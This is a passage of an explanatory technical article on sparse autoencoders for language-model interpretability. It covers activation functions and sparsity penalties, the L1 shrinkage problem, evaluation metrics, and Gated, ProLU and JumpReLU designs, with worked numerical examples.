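# Activation functions and sparsity penalties in sparse autoencoders for interpretability

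## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what do its activation function and sparsity penalty do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts a person can understand. It has a single hidden layer, far wider than its input, and it learns to reproduce the input while switching on only a few hidden units at a time. Each hidden unit is a *latent*. The hope is that each latent corresponds to one *feature* of the larger model, meaning some property that the model represents, such as the text being in Arabic. (Papers often use the word "feature" for both, which is unfortunate, because the match between the two is the thing that needs showing.)

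SAE designers have to choose an activation function, which determines which latents are active and how strongly, and a sparsity penalty, which determines how much active latents add to the training loss.

### Why not just read the neurons?

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Studying these activations one neuron at a time often works poorly because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

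The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, spread over many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When the features were rare, it represented more of them, using directions that were not at right angles.

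This packing causes interference, which makes one active feature look like slight activity in its neighbours. If features are rarely active, two are seldom active at once, and a nonlinear activation function can filter out the small false activations. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this applies to real networks.

A neuron can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one feature, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The model therefore does better with a polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. They also trained models in which only one neuron fires at a time, and the neurons still responded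 to unrelated things.

Researchers disagree about how poorly neurons serve as units for interpretation. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a model's MLP layers (the fully connected layers inside each block) are as sparse a basis as SAEs. This weakens the case for replacing neurons by default, but some neurons may still be hard to interpret, because a neuron can fire rarely and still fire for several reasons.

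### A dictionary of directions

If features are directions, and there are more of them than dimensions, then we can look for a large dictionary of directions from which a few entries add up to any given activation vector. This is an old problem called sparse dictionary learning. With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations give the same vector, so we can't tell from the vector alone which features are present. Requiring that only a few be active makes it possible to choose among these combinations.

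Finding the sparsest combination exactly is computationally intractable in general. Some methods approximate it better than an SAE does, and Bricken and colleagues tried several. They chose the SAE partly because it can handle billions of training examples, and partly because a very strong algorithm might find features that the model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers, which makes that less likely.

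### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x$ be a vector of $n$ activations, and let the SAE have $M$ latents, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The SAE computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. For each latent, it takes the dot product of $x$ with that latent's encoder direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and adds a bias to get the latent's pre-activation. The activation function $\sigma$ then turns the pre-activations into the activations $f_i$, which are zero or positive. The second equation is the decoder. Each latent has a decoder direction $d_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), and these directions make up the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each activation by its latent's decoder direction, then adds the results to a constant vector $b_{\text{dec}}$.

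Training adjusts all the weights and biases to make this loss small, on average over a large set of activations:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. $S$ is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For a dictionary of a given size, the two terms trade off, because using fewer active latents generally makes the reconstruction worse.

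Most designs in use differ in $\sigma$ and $S$. The original $\sigma$ was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) fits the main later variants into the same two equations. JumpReLU sets pre-activations below a learned threshold to zero, while TopK keeps only the $K$ largest pre-activations and needs no penalty.

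A small case can be worked by hand. Take two dimensions and three latents, with decoder directions of length 1 spaced evenly around a circle:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

Suppose the encoder uses the same three vectors as its directions, the biases are zero, and $\sigma$ is ReLU. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, then $x = (2, 0)$ and the pre-activations are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving $f = (2, 0, 0)$. The decoder then returns $2d_1 = (2, 0)$, which reconstructs $x$ exactly using one latent.

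Now suppose the first two features are both present with strength 1. Then $x = d_1 + d_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$, the pre-activations are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the output is half as long as $x$, giving a squared error of 0.25. This error comes from interference between the features. Two dimensions can represent all three features without interference as long as only one is present at a time.

To see what the penalty adds, suppose we keep the same decoder but multiply the encoder directions by 2/3 and give each latent a bias of 5/3. For $x = (2, 0)$ the activations are now $(3, 1, 1)$, and since $3d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = (2, 0)$, the copy is again perfect. This encoder copies every input of length up to 2.5 perfectly, including the one with two features that the first encoder could not. Squared error alone would therefore favour it, even though all three latents are on all the time, so the list of active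 latents doesn't show which features are present. Adding a penalty on the sum of the activations, with $\lambda = 0.1$, favours the sparse code on both inputs. On the first, the loss is 0.5 for $(3, 1, 1)$ and 0.2 for $(2, 0, 0)$. On the second, it is again 0.5 for the dense code, and 0.35 for the sparse code with its error included.

### Two jobs for one encoder

An encoder has to determine whether a latent is active and estimate how active it is. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) clearly distinguished these two tasks, and much of the later work on activation functions follows from that distinction.

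With ReLU, a latent is active if its pre-activation is above zero, and the same number is also the estimate of its strength. Suppose interference regularly gives a latent a pre-activation of 0.3 when its feature is absent. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes these false activations, but it also reduces every correct activation by 0.3.

### Why L1 came first

The aim is to keep L0 low, where L0 is the number of latents active on an input. A person who wants to understand an activation vector has to look at each active latent.

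L0 has no useful gradient. Training computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. In the example, changing the first latent from 2 to 1.99 leaves the count at 1, so the slope is zero and doesn't indicate which way to move the weights. The count jumps only when a latent turns on or off.

The L1 penalty replaces the count of active latents with the sum of their activations, $\|f\|_1 = \sum_i f_i$. Its slope with respect to each active latent is $\lambda$, whatever the size of the activation. This pushes latents that contribute little to the reconstruction to zero, as intended, but it also makes the activations of latents that should be large too small, an effect called shrinkage.

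L1 has a second defect, which is easier to fix. In the earlier example with $x = (2, 0)$ and the sparse encoder, suppose we halve all the encoder directions and double all the decoder directions. The activations become $(1, 0, 0)$, the first decoder direction becomes $(2, 0)$, and the output is still $(2, 0)$. The decomposition is the same, with one latent active, but the L1 penalty has fallen from 2 to 1. Repeating the rescaling brings the penalty as close to zero as we like, so L1 exerts no real pressure towards sparsity if training can rescale the weights this way.

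The first remedy was to hold every decoder direction at length 1, and Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs that way. They found that simply resetting the lengths after each training step interfered slightly with the optimiser, and got a small improvement by first removing the part of each update that would change a direction's length. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead leave the lengths free and weight each activation by the length of its decoder direction:

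$$S(f) = \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|_2.$$

In the example, the penalty is 2 × 1 before the rescaling and 1 × 2 after it, so rescaling no longer lowers it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in *Jumping Ahead*, call this the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty and credit it to Conerly and colleagues (2024). It does not reduce shrinkage.

### The 2023 starting point

ReLU with an L1 penalty became the standard baseline through two projects in autumn 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual stream (the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to) of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. Their SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents,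 and they studied one with 4,096 in detail.

One of those latents successfully detects Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% when its activation is above 5. No single neuron detects Arabic script similarly well. However, only 25% of the tokens that barely activate the latent are Arabic. One author also rated latents and neurons on a scale that ran up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median neuron got 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median for latents, rated over separate ranges of activation strength, was 12. The sample was small (162 latents and neurons in all), but the gap is hard to attribute to chance.

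Cunningham and colleagues used the same vectors for encoding and decoding, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should be roughly the direction that represents it. Bricken and colleagues let the encoder and decoder vectors differ. They found that when several latents have similar decoder directions, their encoder directions move apart during training, which helps to distinguish the latents. Later baselines mostly let the vectors differ too.

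### How researchers measure the result

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of nonzero latents per token. It should be reported with a measure of reconstruction fidelity, because an SAE whose latents are all zero is perfectly sparse but reconstructs its input poorly.

The simplest fidelity measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE is no better than that guess. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, report this ratio as normalised mean squared error. The three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, each used fewer than 300 latents per token and left at most 35% of the variance unexplained.

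Some errors matter more to the model than others, though, so researchers also put the SAE's output in place of the original activations, let the model carry on from there, and see how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. The increase in its prediction loss is the added loss. A related figure, loss recovered, compares this increase with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros:

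$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with SAE} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{original loss}}.$$

The percentage of loss recovered depends on how much zeroing the activations raises the loss, so the added loss alone is a safer measure. If the original loss is 2.0 and the SAE raises it to 2.3, the SAE recovers 85% when zeroing raises the loss to 4, but 97% when zeroing raises it to 12. Zeroing the residual stream severely damages a model's predictions, so SAEs there are almost bound to score well. Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4. It recovers 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 running on its output predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Bricken and colleagues report 79% for their main SAE and 94.5% for their largest, and warn that these figures are probably overestimates.

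A dead latent is one that has stopped activating. Templeton and colleagues count a latent as dead if it does not activate over 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues use the same definition. A ReLU latent that outputs zero on every input receives no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Dead latents can waste much of an SAE's capacity. In the three SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, with the highest share in the largest SAE. Bricken and colleagues addressed this by periodically resetting inactive latents to point towards inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

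None of these numbers measures whether a latent is interpretable. People can rate this, but slowly, so most large comparisons rely on automated interpretability scoring, which Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023 for neurons. A language model sees passages on which a latent activates and writes a short explanation. A model then uses only that explanation to predict how strongly the latent activates on each token of new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Among the first five latents in one of Cunningham and colleagues' dictionaries, the explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning its predictions were slightly negatively correlated with the real activations.

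An explanation can be far too broad and still score well if the test passages are mostly the latent's strongest examples mixed with random text. Gao and colleagues cite an example from Bills and colleagues of a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" gets a high score because random text rarely contains the word in other settings. Bricken and colleagues made the test harder by drawing passages from the whole range of activation strengths.

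Even so, when they randomly shuffled their language model's weights and trained an SAE on the shuffled model, the median score was higher than for the real model. Many of the shuffled model's latents fire on only one particular token, which makes them easy to predict. The human ratings, however, were higher for the real model.

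## Why does an L1 penalty make feature activations too small?

Shrinkage follows from the L1 loss in a few lines of algebra. Take one feature that doesn't overlap with any other, present with strength $g$, and a latent whose decoder direction has length 1 and points exactly the right way. The only thing left to choose is the latent's activation $a$. The squared error is $(a-g)^2$ and the penalty is $\lambda a$, so the loss is

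$$(a-g)^2 + \lambda a, \qquad a \ge 0.$$

The slope of this loss is $2(a-g)+\lambda$. At the correct value, $a=g$, the squared error has zero slope but the penalty still has slope $\lambda$, so making $a$ slightly smaller lowers the loss. The loss goes on falling until the two slopes cancel, at $a = g-\lambda/2$. If $g$ is below $\lambda/2$, the slope is positive all the way down to zero, and the best activation is zero. One formula covers both cases:

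$$a = \max(g-\lambda/2,\; 0).$$

This operation is soft thresholding. (Papers that put a factor of ½ in front of the squared error get $\lambda$ in place of $\lambda/2$.) Statisticians know soft thresholding from the Lasso ("least absolute shrinkage and selection operator"), a form of regression with an L1 penalty. Gao and colleagues trace the shrinkage problem back to Tibshirani's 1996 paper on the Lasso.

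With $\lambda = 1$, every activation loses 0.5 or falls to zero:

| True strength | Activation under L1 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 25% |

Because the penalty shrinks each active feature by the same amount, weak features lose the largest share of their strength. This distorts comparisons between features, so the strongest feature here is about 3.3 times as strong as the middle one, but its activation is 15 times as large. The middle latent is also close to switching off, since the loss is 0.35 at an activation of 0.1 and 0.36 at zero.

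Setting the weakest latent to zero makes the code sparser, but cutting the strongest from 2.0 to 1.5 does not, because that latent is active either way. The conference version of the Gated SAE paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al.), attributes the problem to a mismatch between what researchers want, which is few active latents, and what training rewards, which is small activations. An SAE can therefore lower its loss by giving up some accuracy without becoming any sparser.

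The decoder can't compensate for the smaller activations by lengthening its direction vectors. Either their length is fixed at 1 or the penalty increases in proportion to it, so the latent's total contribution is still too small by $\lambda/2$.

### When features overlap

Real features overlap, so the loss of strength depends on the angles between them. With the same three directions spaced evenly around a circle and $\lambda = 0.1$, an isolated feature would lose 0.05. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, their directions partly cancel, so $d_1 + d_2$ has length 1. Reducing both activations by $t$ then adds only $t^2$ to the squared error while saving $0.2t$ in penalty. The best choice is $t = 0.1$, so each feature loses twice as much as it would alone. If the two directions were 60 degrees apart instead of 120, each feature would lose only about 0.03.

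An ideal solver would choose these activations for a given dictionary. An SAE has to approximate them with a single matrix multiplication and an activation function, which introduces another source of error.

### How ReLU contributes

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan et al.) illustrates this with the trade-off described earlier, in which lowering a ReLU latent's bias removes false activations but reduces the correct ones by the same amount.

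This is soft thresholding again. For an isolated feature whose pre-activation equals its strength, lowering a ReLU latent's bias by $\lambda/2$ gives exactly the activation that minimises the L1 loss. But the trade-off affects any method that lowers a ReLU's bias to remove false activations, with or without an L1 penalty.

A steeper encoder could only partly compensate. Suppose interference produces pre-activations of up to 0.3, and the true values are 1 and 2. Lowering the bias by 0.3 leaves 0.7 and 1.7. Multiplying the encoder weights and bias by 1.43 brings the first back to 1, but raises the second to 2.43. One straight line can't remove everything below 0.3 and also return every larger value unchanged. JumpReLU and Gated SAEs avoid this problem by separating the threshold from the estimate of strength.

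### Evidence from a small language model

Gao and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey (2024) with pointing out that SAEs shrink activations in this way. Wright and Sharkey called the problem feature suppression and studied it in the residual stream of Pythia-70M. Their practical motivation was a finding by Cunningham and colleagues that replacing the activations at layer 2 of this model with an SAE's output raised its perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, and is roughly the number of tokens over which the model's prediction is spread.

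Their loss divides the squared error by the number of dimensions, $d$, and multiplies the L1 penalty by a coefficient $c$. Multiplying the whole loss by $d$ gives the form used above with $\lambda = cd$, so an isolated feature's activation should shrink by $cd/2$. Pythia-70M's residual stream has 512 dimensions and they used $c = 0.002$, so the predicted shrinkage is 0.512, almost the same as in the table above.

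They trained an SAE with 2,048 latents at each of six layers, on 100 million tokens of web text repeated six times. Between 13 and 81 latents were active per token. The reconstructions had on average 84% to 89% of the length of the original activation vectors in the first five layers, and 99.5% in the last.

Wright and Sharkey then tried to repair the trained SAEs. They gave each latent a scale factor between the encoder and the decoder, and trained parts of the SAE further without the penalty. Whenever they let the encoder change, many more latents became active, but an SAE is meant to have few active at once. They therefore froze the encoder so that exactly the same latents would be active as before.

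Training only the scale factors cut the squared error by 6% and closed 16% of the perplexity gap (the rise in perplexity that the SAE causes). Training the decoder as well cut the error by about 9% and closed 24% of the gap. In a control, training the original SAE for just as long with its penalty still in place changed the error by only 0.2% and the gap by only 0.5%. So removing the penalty helped, but new scales and a retrained decoder still left more than 90% of the squared error.

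### Why did frequency matter?

According to the derivation, shrinkage should not depend on how often a feature occurs. If the feature's latent stays off on inputs without the feature, those inputs add nothing to either term of the loss. Making the feature rarer therefore scales down both terms by the same factor, which doesn't change the best activation.

Wright and Sharkey checked this at layer 5 by measuring how much fine-tuning had scaled up each latent. As predicted, weakly activating latents were scaled up by a larger multiple (the correlation with log strength was −0.71). The absolute increase in activation was almost uncorrelated with strength (−0.08), which fits a constant loss. Fine-tuning raised frequently active latents the most, with log frequency having a correlation of 0.79 with the multiple and 0.57 with the absolute increase.

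Frequency could also affect activations through regression dilution. When we fit a line that predicts one quantity from another, noise in the predictor makes the fitted slope too small. For a latent, the noise is interference from other features. When a feature is rare, a larger share of its latent's activations may be false, and the activations that fit the data best become smaller. This happens even without a sparsity penalty.

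Wright and Sharkey reasoned that dilution comes from the encoder, which they had frozen, so fine-tuning couldn't correct it and frequency should still have shown no relationship with the scaling. But dilution might also affect the scale factors themselves. Suppose a feature has strength 2 and its latent reports 1.5. With no false activations, the best scale factor is 2/1.5, or 1.33. Now add three false activations of 0.5 for every true one. The factor that minimises the squared error is

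$$\frac{1.5 \times 2}{1.5^2 + 3 \times 0.5^2} = 1.$$

Fine-tuning would not change this latent, even though its true activations are still a quarter too small. If rare latents have more false activations, they would get smaller corrections, as seen at layer 5. This is only a possible explanation, and testing it would require knowing which activations are false.

### A better measure of shrinkage

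The length of a reconstruction is an imperfect measure of shrinkage, because missing features also make the reconstruction shorter. Suppose an activation contains two features at right angles with strengths 2 and 1, and the SAE has a latent only for the first. Even if that latent's activation is exactly 2, the reconstruction has length 2 and the original has length 2.24, a ratio of 89%. The ratios that Wright and Sharkey first found could therefore be partly due to missing features. The change after fine-tuning is stronger evidence of shrinkage, because the ratios in the first five layers rose to between 92% and 98% with the same latents active.

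Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a measure that allows for this, the relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$. It is the number by which we should divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to make their squared error as small as possible:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x}\cdot x]}.$$

A $\gamma$ of 1 means that rescaling the whole reconstruction would not improve it, and a value below 1 indicates shrinkage. In the example with a missing feature, the numerator and denominator are both 4, so $\gamma$ is 1, which correctly indicates no shrinkage.

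"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" (2024) measured $\gamma$ for SAEs trained on the MLP neurons of GELU-1L, a one-layer language model. The ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty had values below 1, and the values fell further as the penalty increased. Gated SAEs stayed close to 1. The same difference appeared in Pythia-2.8B, which is about 40 times the size of the model Wright and Sharkey used.

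Because $\gamma$ is a single number, it can still hide errors in the weak activations. If the three features in the table occur together and their directions are orthogonal, $\gamma$ is 0.74. Dividing the activations by $\gamma$ raises 0.1 to 0.14 and 1.5 to 2.03. The corrected reconstruction has a $\gamma$ of exactly 1, but the activation of the feature with strength 0.6 is still less than a quarter of what it should be. Strong activations dominate the average, so $\gamma$ reveals little about the weak ones, which L1 affects most.

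Later work finds shrinkage of a similar order. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) again used Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents at layer 3, and found that plain L1 lost up to about 25% of magnitude when around 22 latents were active. Their explanation is that many features in a language model are correlated, so keeping the unwanted ones off takes a large penalty, which shrinks the wanted ones more. They also report a ratio of 0.954 for a TopK SAE with 128 active latents. TopK has no penalty on size, so a ratio slightly below 1 doesn't necessarily indicate L1-style shrinkage.

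### Does correcting the activations solve the problem?

If shrinkage were the only harm L1 did, we could train with L1 and correct the activations afterwards. Two experiments from 2024 tested how much this correction helps.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze trained ReLU SAEs for GELU-1L and learned a scale and a shift for each latent. These changed only the estimated activation strengths, while the original encoder still determined which latents were active. The shift is useful because the L1 penalty subtracts a constant from the activations. If a latent's strengths of 0.6 and 2.0 are estimated as 0.1 and 1.5, adding 0.5 corrects both, but no single multiplier can.

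The correction removed the shrinkage but only slightly improved the loss recovered. The corrected SAEs still performed much worse than Gated SAEs with the same number of latents. Since the corrected SAEs kept their old encoder and decoder directions, Rajamanoharan and colleagues concluded that Gated SAEs do better mainly because they learn better directions.

Gao and colleagues used a more flexible correction, in which each activation could change separately on every input. They ran an SAE on an input, recorded which latents were active, and, with the decoder fixed, searched for the positive activations of those latents that would minimise the squared error. In the running example, this would restore 0.6 and 2.0 exactly and leave out only the feature with strength 0.3, reducing the squared error from 0.59 to 0.09.

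This refinement raised the activations of ReLU SAEs on average, as we would expect if L1 had made them too small. It changed the activations of TopK SAEs less, and in no consistent direction. It reduced both the squared error and the added loss for both types, but closed only part of the gap between them. Because the refined activations are the best available for a given dictionary and set of active latents, the rest of the gap must come from the dictionary or the choice of latents. Gao and colleagues did not try to separate these two causes.

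Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the refinement test on a tiny network that compresses 32 known synthetic features into eight dimensions. With about four latents active, refinement cut the L1 SAE's squared error by 91% and raised its activations by 22.5% on average. Refinement also cut the TopK SAE's error by 65% but barely changed its average activation (−0.05%). A large fall in error therefore doesn't by itself show shrinkage, because some of it comes from correcting activations that were too high or too low by chance.

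Before refinement, the average errors were 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. A 91% cut would bring the L1 error to about 0.0013, so better activations seem to be enough to close the gap in this toy setting, unlike in the language models that Gao and colleagues tested. But L1 also recovered fewer feature directions. The network represented 22 of its 32 features well, and Bal found closely matching decoder directions for all 22 with TopK but only about 17 on average with L1. With around ten active latents, both methods found only about a quarter, so L1 did not always recover fewer directions than TopK.

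### What L1 does to the directions

These results make it likely that L1 affects the directions an SAE learns as well as the size of its activations. It is less clear whether the damage is mainly in the encoder or in the dictionary.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to separate the two by keeping only the decoders. They reconstructed activations from each decoder's dictionary using gradient pursuit, an algorithm that selects dictionary entries step by step and refits their strengths. Gated dictionaries did slightly better at most levels of sparsity, but the best ReLU dictionary was about as good as the best Gated one. This suggests that much of the Gated SAE's advantage comes from its encoder.

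The best ReLU dictionary came from an SAE with about 99 active latents (L0), and the best Gated one from an SAE with about 20. Even when limited to ten latents, the algorithm often did better with a dictionary trained at an L0 of about 100 than with one trained at about ten. A heavy sparsity penalty may therefore make a dictionary worse even for the sparse reconstructions it is supposed to encourage.

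*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) hypothesizes that shrinkage itself may lead ReLU SAEs to learn different and less faithful features than TopK SAEs. L1 can also influence feature directions without shrinkage. Suppose the SAE has to reconstruct the activation $(1, 0)$. One latent pointing in that direction can reconstruct it with an activation of 1. Two latents, one 60 degrees to each side, can also reconstruct it with activations of 1 each. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the L1 penalty is twice as large for the second.

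When a TopK SAE allows two active latents, its training objective doesn't favor either solution. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2. Without the penalty, 93.6% of the 50 most important latents were only weakly aligned with the direction in which the activations vary most. With the largest penalty tested, the figure was 73%, and SAEs trained from different random starts learned more similar directions. So L1 doesn't always harm the learned directions. When several dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well, penalizing total activation can help select among them.

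## How can an autoencoder learn a threshold for each feature?

Two designs from 2024 separate the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of its strength. Gated SAEs keep the L1 penalty but apply it only to the decision. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and penalise L0 directly, which makes training harder because L0 has no useful gradient.

### Gated SAEs

A Gated SAE has two encoder paths. The gate path computes a pre-activation for each latent and turns the latent on if this number is above zero. The magnitude path computes a second number and passes it through a ReLU, and the result is the latent's activation if the gate is open:

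$$f(x) = H(\pi_{\text{gate}}(x)) \odot \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{mag}}\,x + b_{\text{mag}}), \qquad \pi_{\text{gate}}(x) = W_{\text{gate}}\,x + b_{\text{gate}}.$$

Here $H$ is the Heaviside step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

A second full encoder would add 50% to the SAE's parameters. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid nearly all of this increase by tying the weights. Each latent uses the same direction in both paths, and the magnitude path multiplies it by a positive factor $e^r$. This adds only two parameters per latent, $r$ and the second bias.

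The obvious loss would add $\lambda$ times the number of open gates to the squared error. But that count has no useful gradient, so they use a loss with three terms instead:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \underbrace{\|x-\hat{x}(f(x))\|_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\lambda\,\|\text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}(x))\|_1}_{\text{sparsity}} + \underbrace{\|x-\hat{x}_{\text{frozen}}(\text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{gate}}(x)))\|_2^2}_{\text{auxiliary}}$$

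The first term is the error of the SAE's actual output. The second is an L1 penalty on the positive gate pre-activations, which by itself would close every gate. The third counteracts this by penalizing the error when the decoder reconstructs the input from the positive gate pre-activations alone, as in an ordinary ReLU SAE. It uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so it trains the gate but not the decoder.

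In the earlier example with $\lambda = 1$ and isolated features of strength 0.3, 0.6 and 2.0, the second and third terms add up to the ordinary L1 loss. The best gate pre-activations are therefore 0.5 below the true strengths, at −0.2, 0.1 and 1.5, so the first gate closes and the other two open. The magnitude path has no penalty, so it can return 0.6 and 2.0 exactly. The gate pre-activations are still too small, but only their signs affect the output.

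Because the decoder runs twice, each training step takes 50% more computation, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU baselines 50% more latents to make the comparison fair. Gated SAEs still recovered more of the loss at the same L0 at every site they tested in Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the residual-stream and MLP-output sites in Gemma-7B. At many sites they needed only about half as many active latents as the baseline. (Rescaling and shifting a ReLU SAE's activations after training gave only a small part of this gain.)

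Some of the baselines had trained badly, though. In Gemma-7B's residual stream, only 1% to 3% of the baseline latents were alive at layer 27, and at layer 20 the share ranged from 3% to 99.9% across runs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute some irregular results to these training problems. They also note that ReLU SAEs tend to have many very weak activations, which raise L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Deleting these after training might close part of the gap with little extra computation.

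### Which parts of the design matter?

Rajamanoharan and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time and retrained on GELU-1L. Giving the two paths completely separate encoders made the results slightly worse, despite the extra parameters, so a latent seems to need only one direction both to detect its feature and to measure that feature's strength. Removing the scale factor $e^r$, so that the two paths could differ only in their biases, also made the results slightly worse.

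Unfreezing the decoder in the auxiliary term also reduced performance. An unfrozen decoder learns partly from the gate pre-activations, which the L1 penalty has shrunk. This result fits the idea that the L1 penalty should influence as few parameters as possible.

A later result makes the case for freezing the decoder less clear. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a second version of Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. This version weighted the gate penalty by the length of each decoder direction and let the auxiliary term train the decoder. It reconstructed about as well as the original at the same sparsity and did not need periodic resets of dead latents. Because they made both changes together, the experiment doesn't show the effect of unfreezing alone.

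The gate penalty also controls L0 only indirectly, so finding the right weight takes trial and error. On Pythia-6.9B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that raising the weight from 7 to 8 lowered L0, averaged over three runs, from about 70 to 58.

### A gate is a threshold

With tied weights, the two paths reduce to one. Take a single latent and write $\rho = e^r$, so that its magnitude direction is $w_{\text{mag}} = \rho\,w_{\text{gate}}$. The gate opens when

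$$w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x + b_{\text{gate}} > 0.$$

Multiplying by $\rho$ and adding $b_{\text{mag}}$ to both sides gives

$$w_{\text{mag}}\cdot x + b_{\text{mag}} > b_{\text{mag}} - \rho\,b_{\text{gate}}.$$

The left side is the pre-activation of the magnitude path, which we can call $z$. The right side is a constant, $\theta$. So the latent returns $z$ when $z$ is above $\theta$ and zero otherwise:

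$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z-\theta).$$

In the example above, $\rho = 1$, $b_{\text{gate}} = -0.5$ and $b_{\text{mag}} = 0$, so the threshold $\theta$ is 0.5. If $\theta$ is negative, the latent behaves like an ordinary ReLU latent, because the ReLU removes negative values.

In the earlier example, where interference reached up to 0.3 and the true values were 1 and 2, a threshold of 0.3 removes the false activations and leaves 1 and 2 unchanged, which no ReLU could do.

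Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that the jump interferes with methods such as integrated gradients, which estimate how much a latent matters by adding up gradients at a series of points between two inputs. If a latent jumps from 0 to $\theta$ between two of these points, the sum misses the change. The researchers also considered whether a more flexible encoder might overfit, since the language model contains no step functions. They saw no sign of this on held-out text or when they inspected latents by hand, but they did not test whether the model uses the directions that the SAE finds.

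### ProLU

Taggart (2024) independently developed nearly the same activation function in *ProLU*. A ProLU latent computes $m = w\cdot x$ and returns $m$ if both $m$ and $m+b$ are positive. For a negative $b$, this is a JumpReLU with threshold $-b$. A similar function called TRec appeared about ten years earlier, but it did not learn a separate threshold for each latent.

Since the true gradient for $b$ is zero, Taggart tried two substitutes. The first treats $b$ like the bias of a ReLU, so its derivative is 1 whenever the latent is active. The second sets the derivative for $b$ to $m$ whenever the latent is active, and changes the derivative for $m$ from 1 to $1+m$. Under both rules, every token that activates the latent moves the threshold, even tokens so far above it that a slightly different threshold would give the same output.

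Taggart kept the L1 penalty, and ProLU still gave a better trade-off between L0 and the language model's added loss than ReLU did. He was unsure why, because ReLU remained among the best when he measured sparsity by L1. ProLU's advantage might come from gradients that happen to favour a low L0. Gao and colleagues later found that ProLU SAEs reconstructed activations less well than Gated or TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

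### JumpReLU with an L0 penalty

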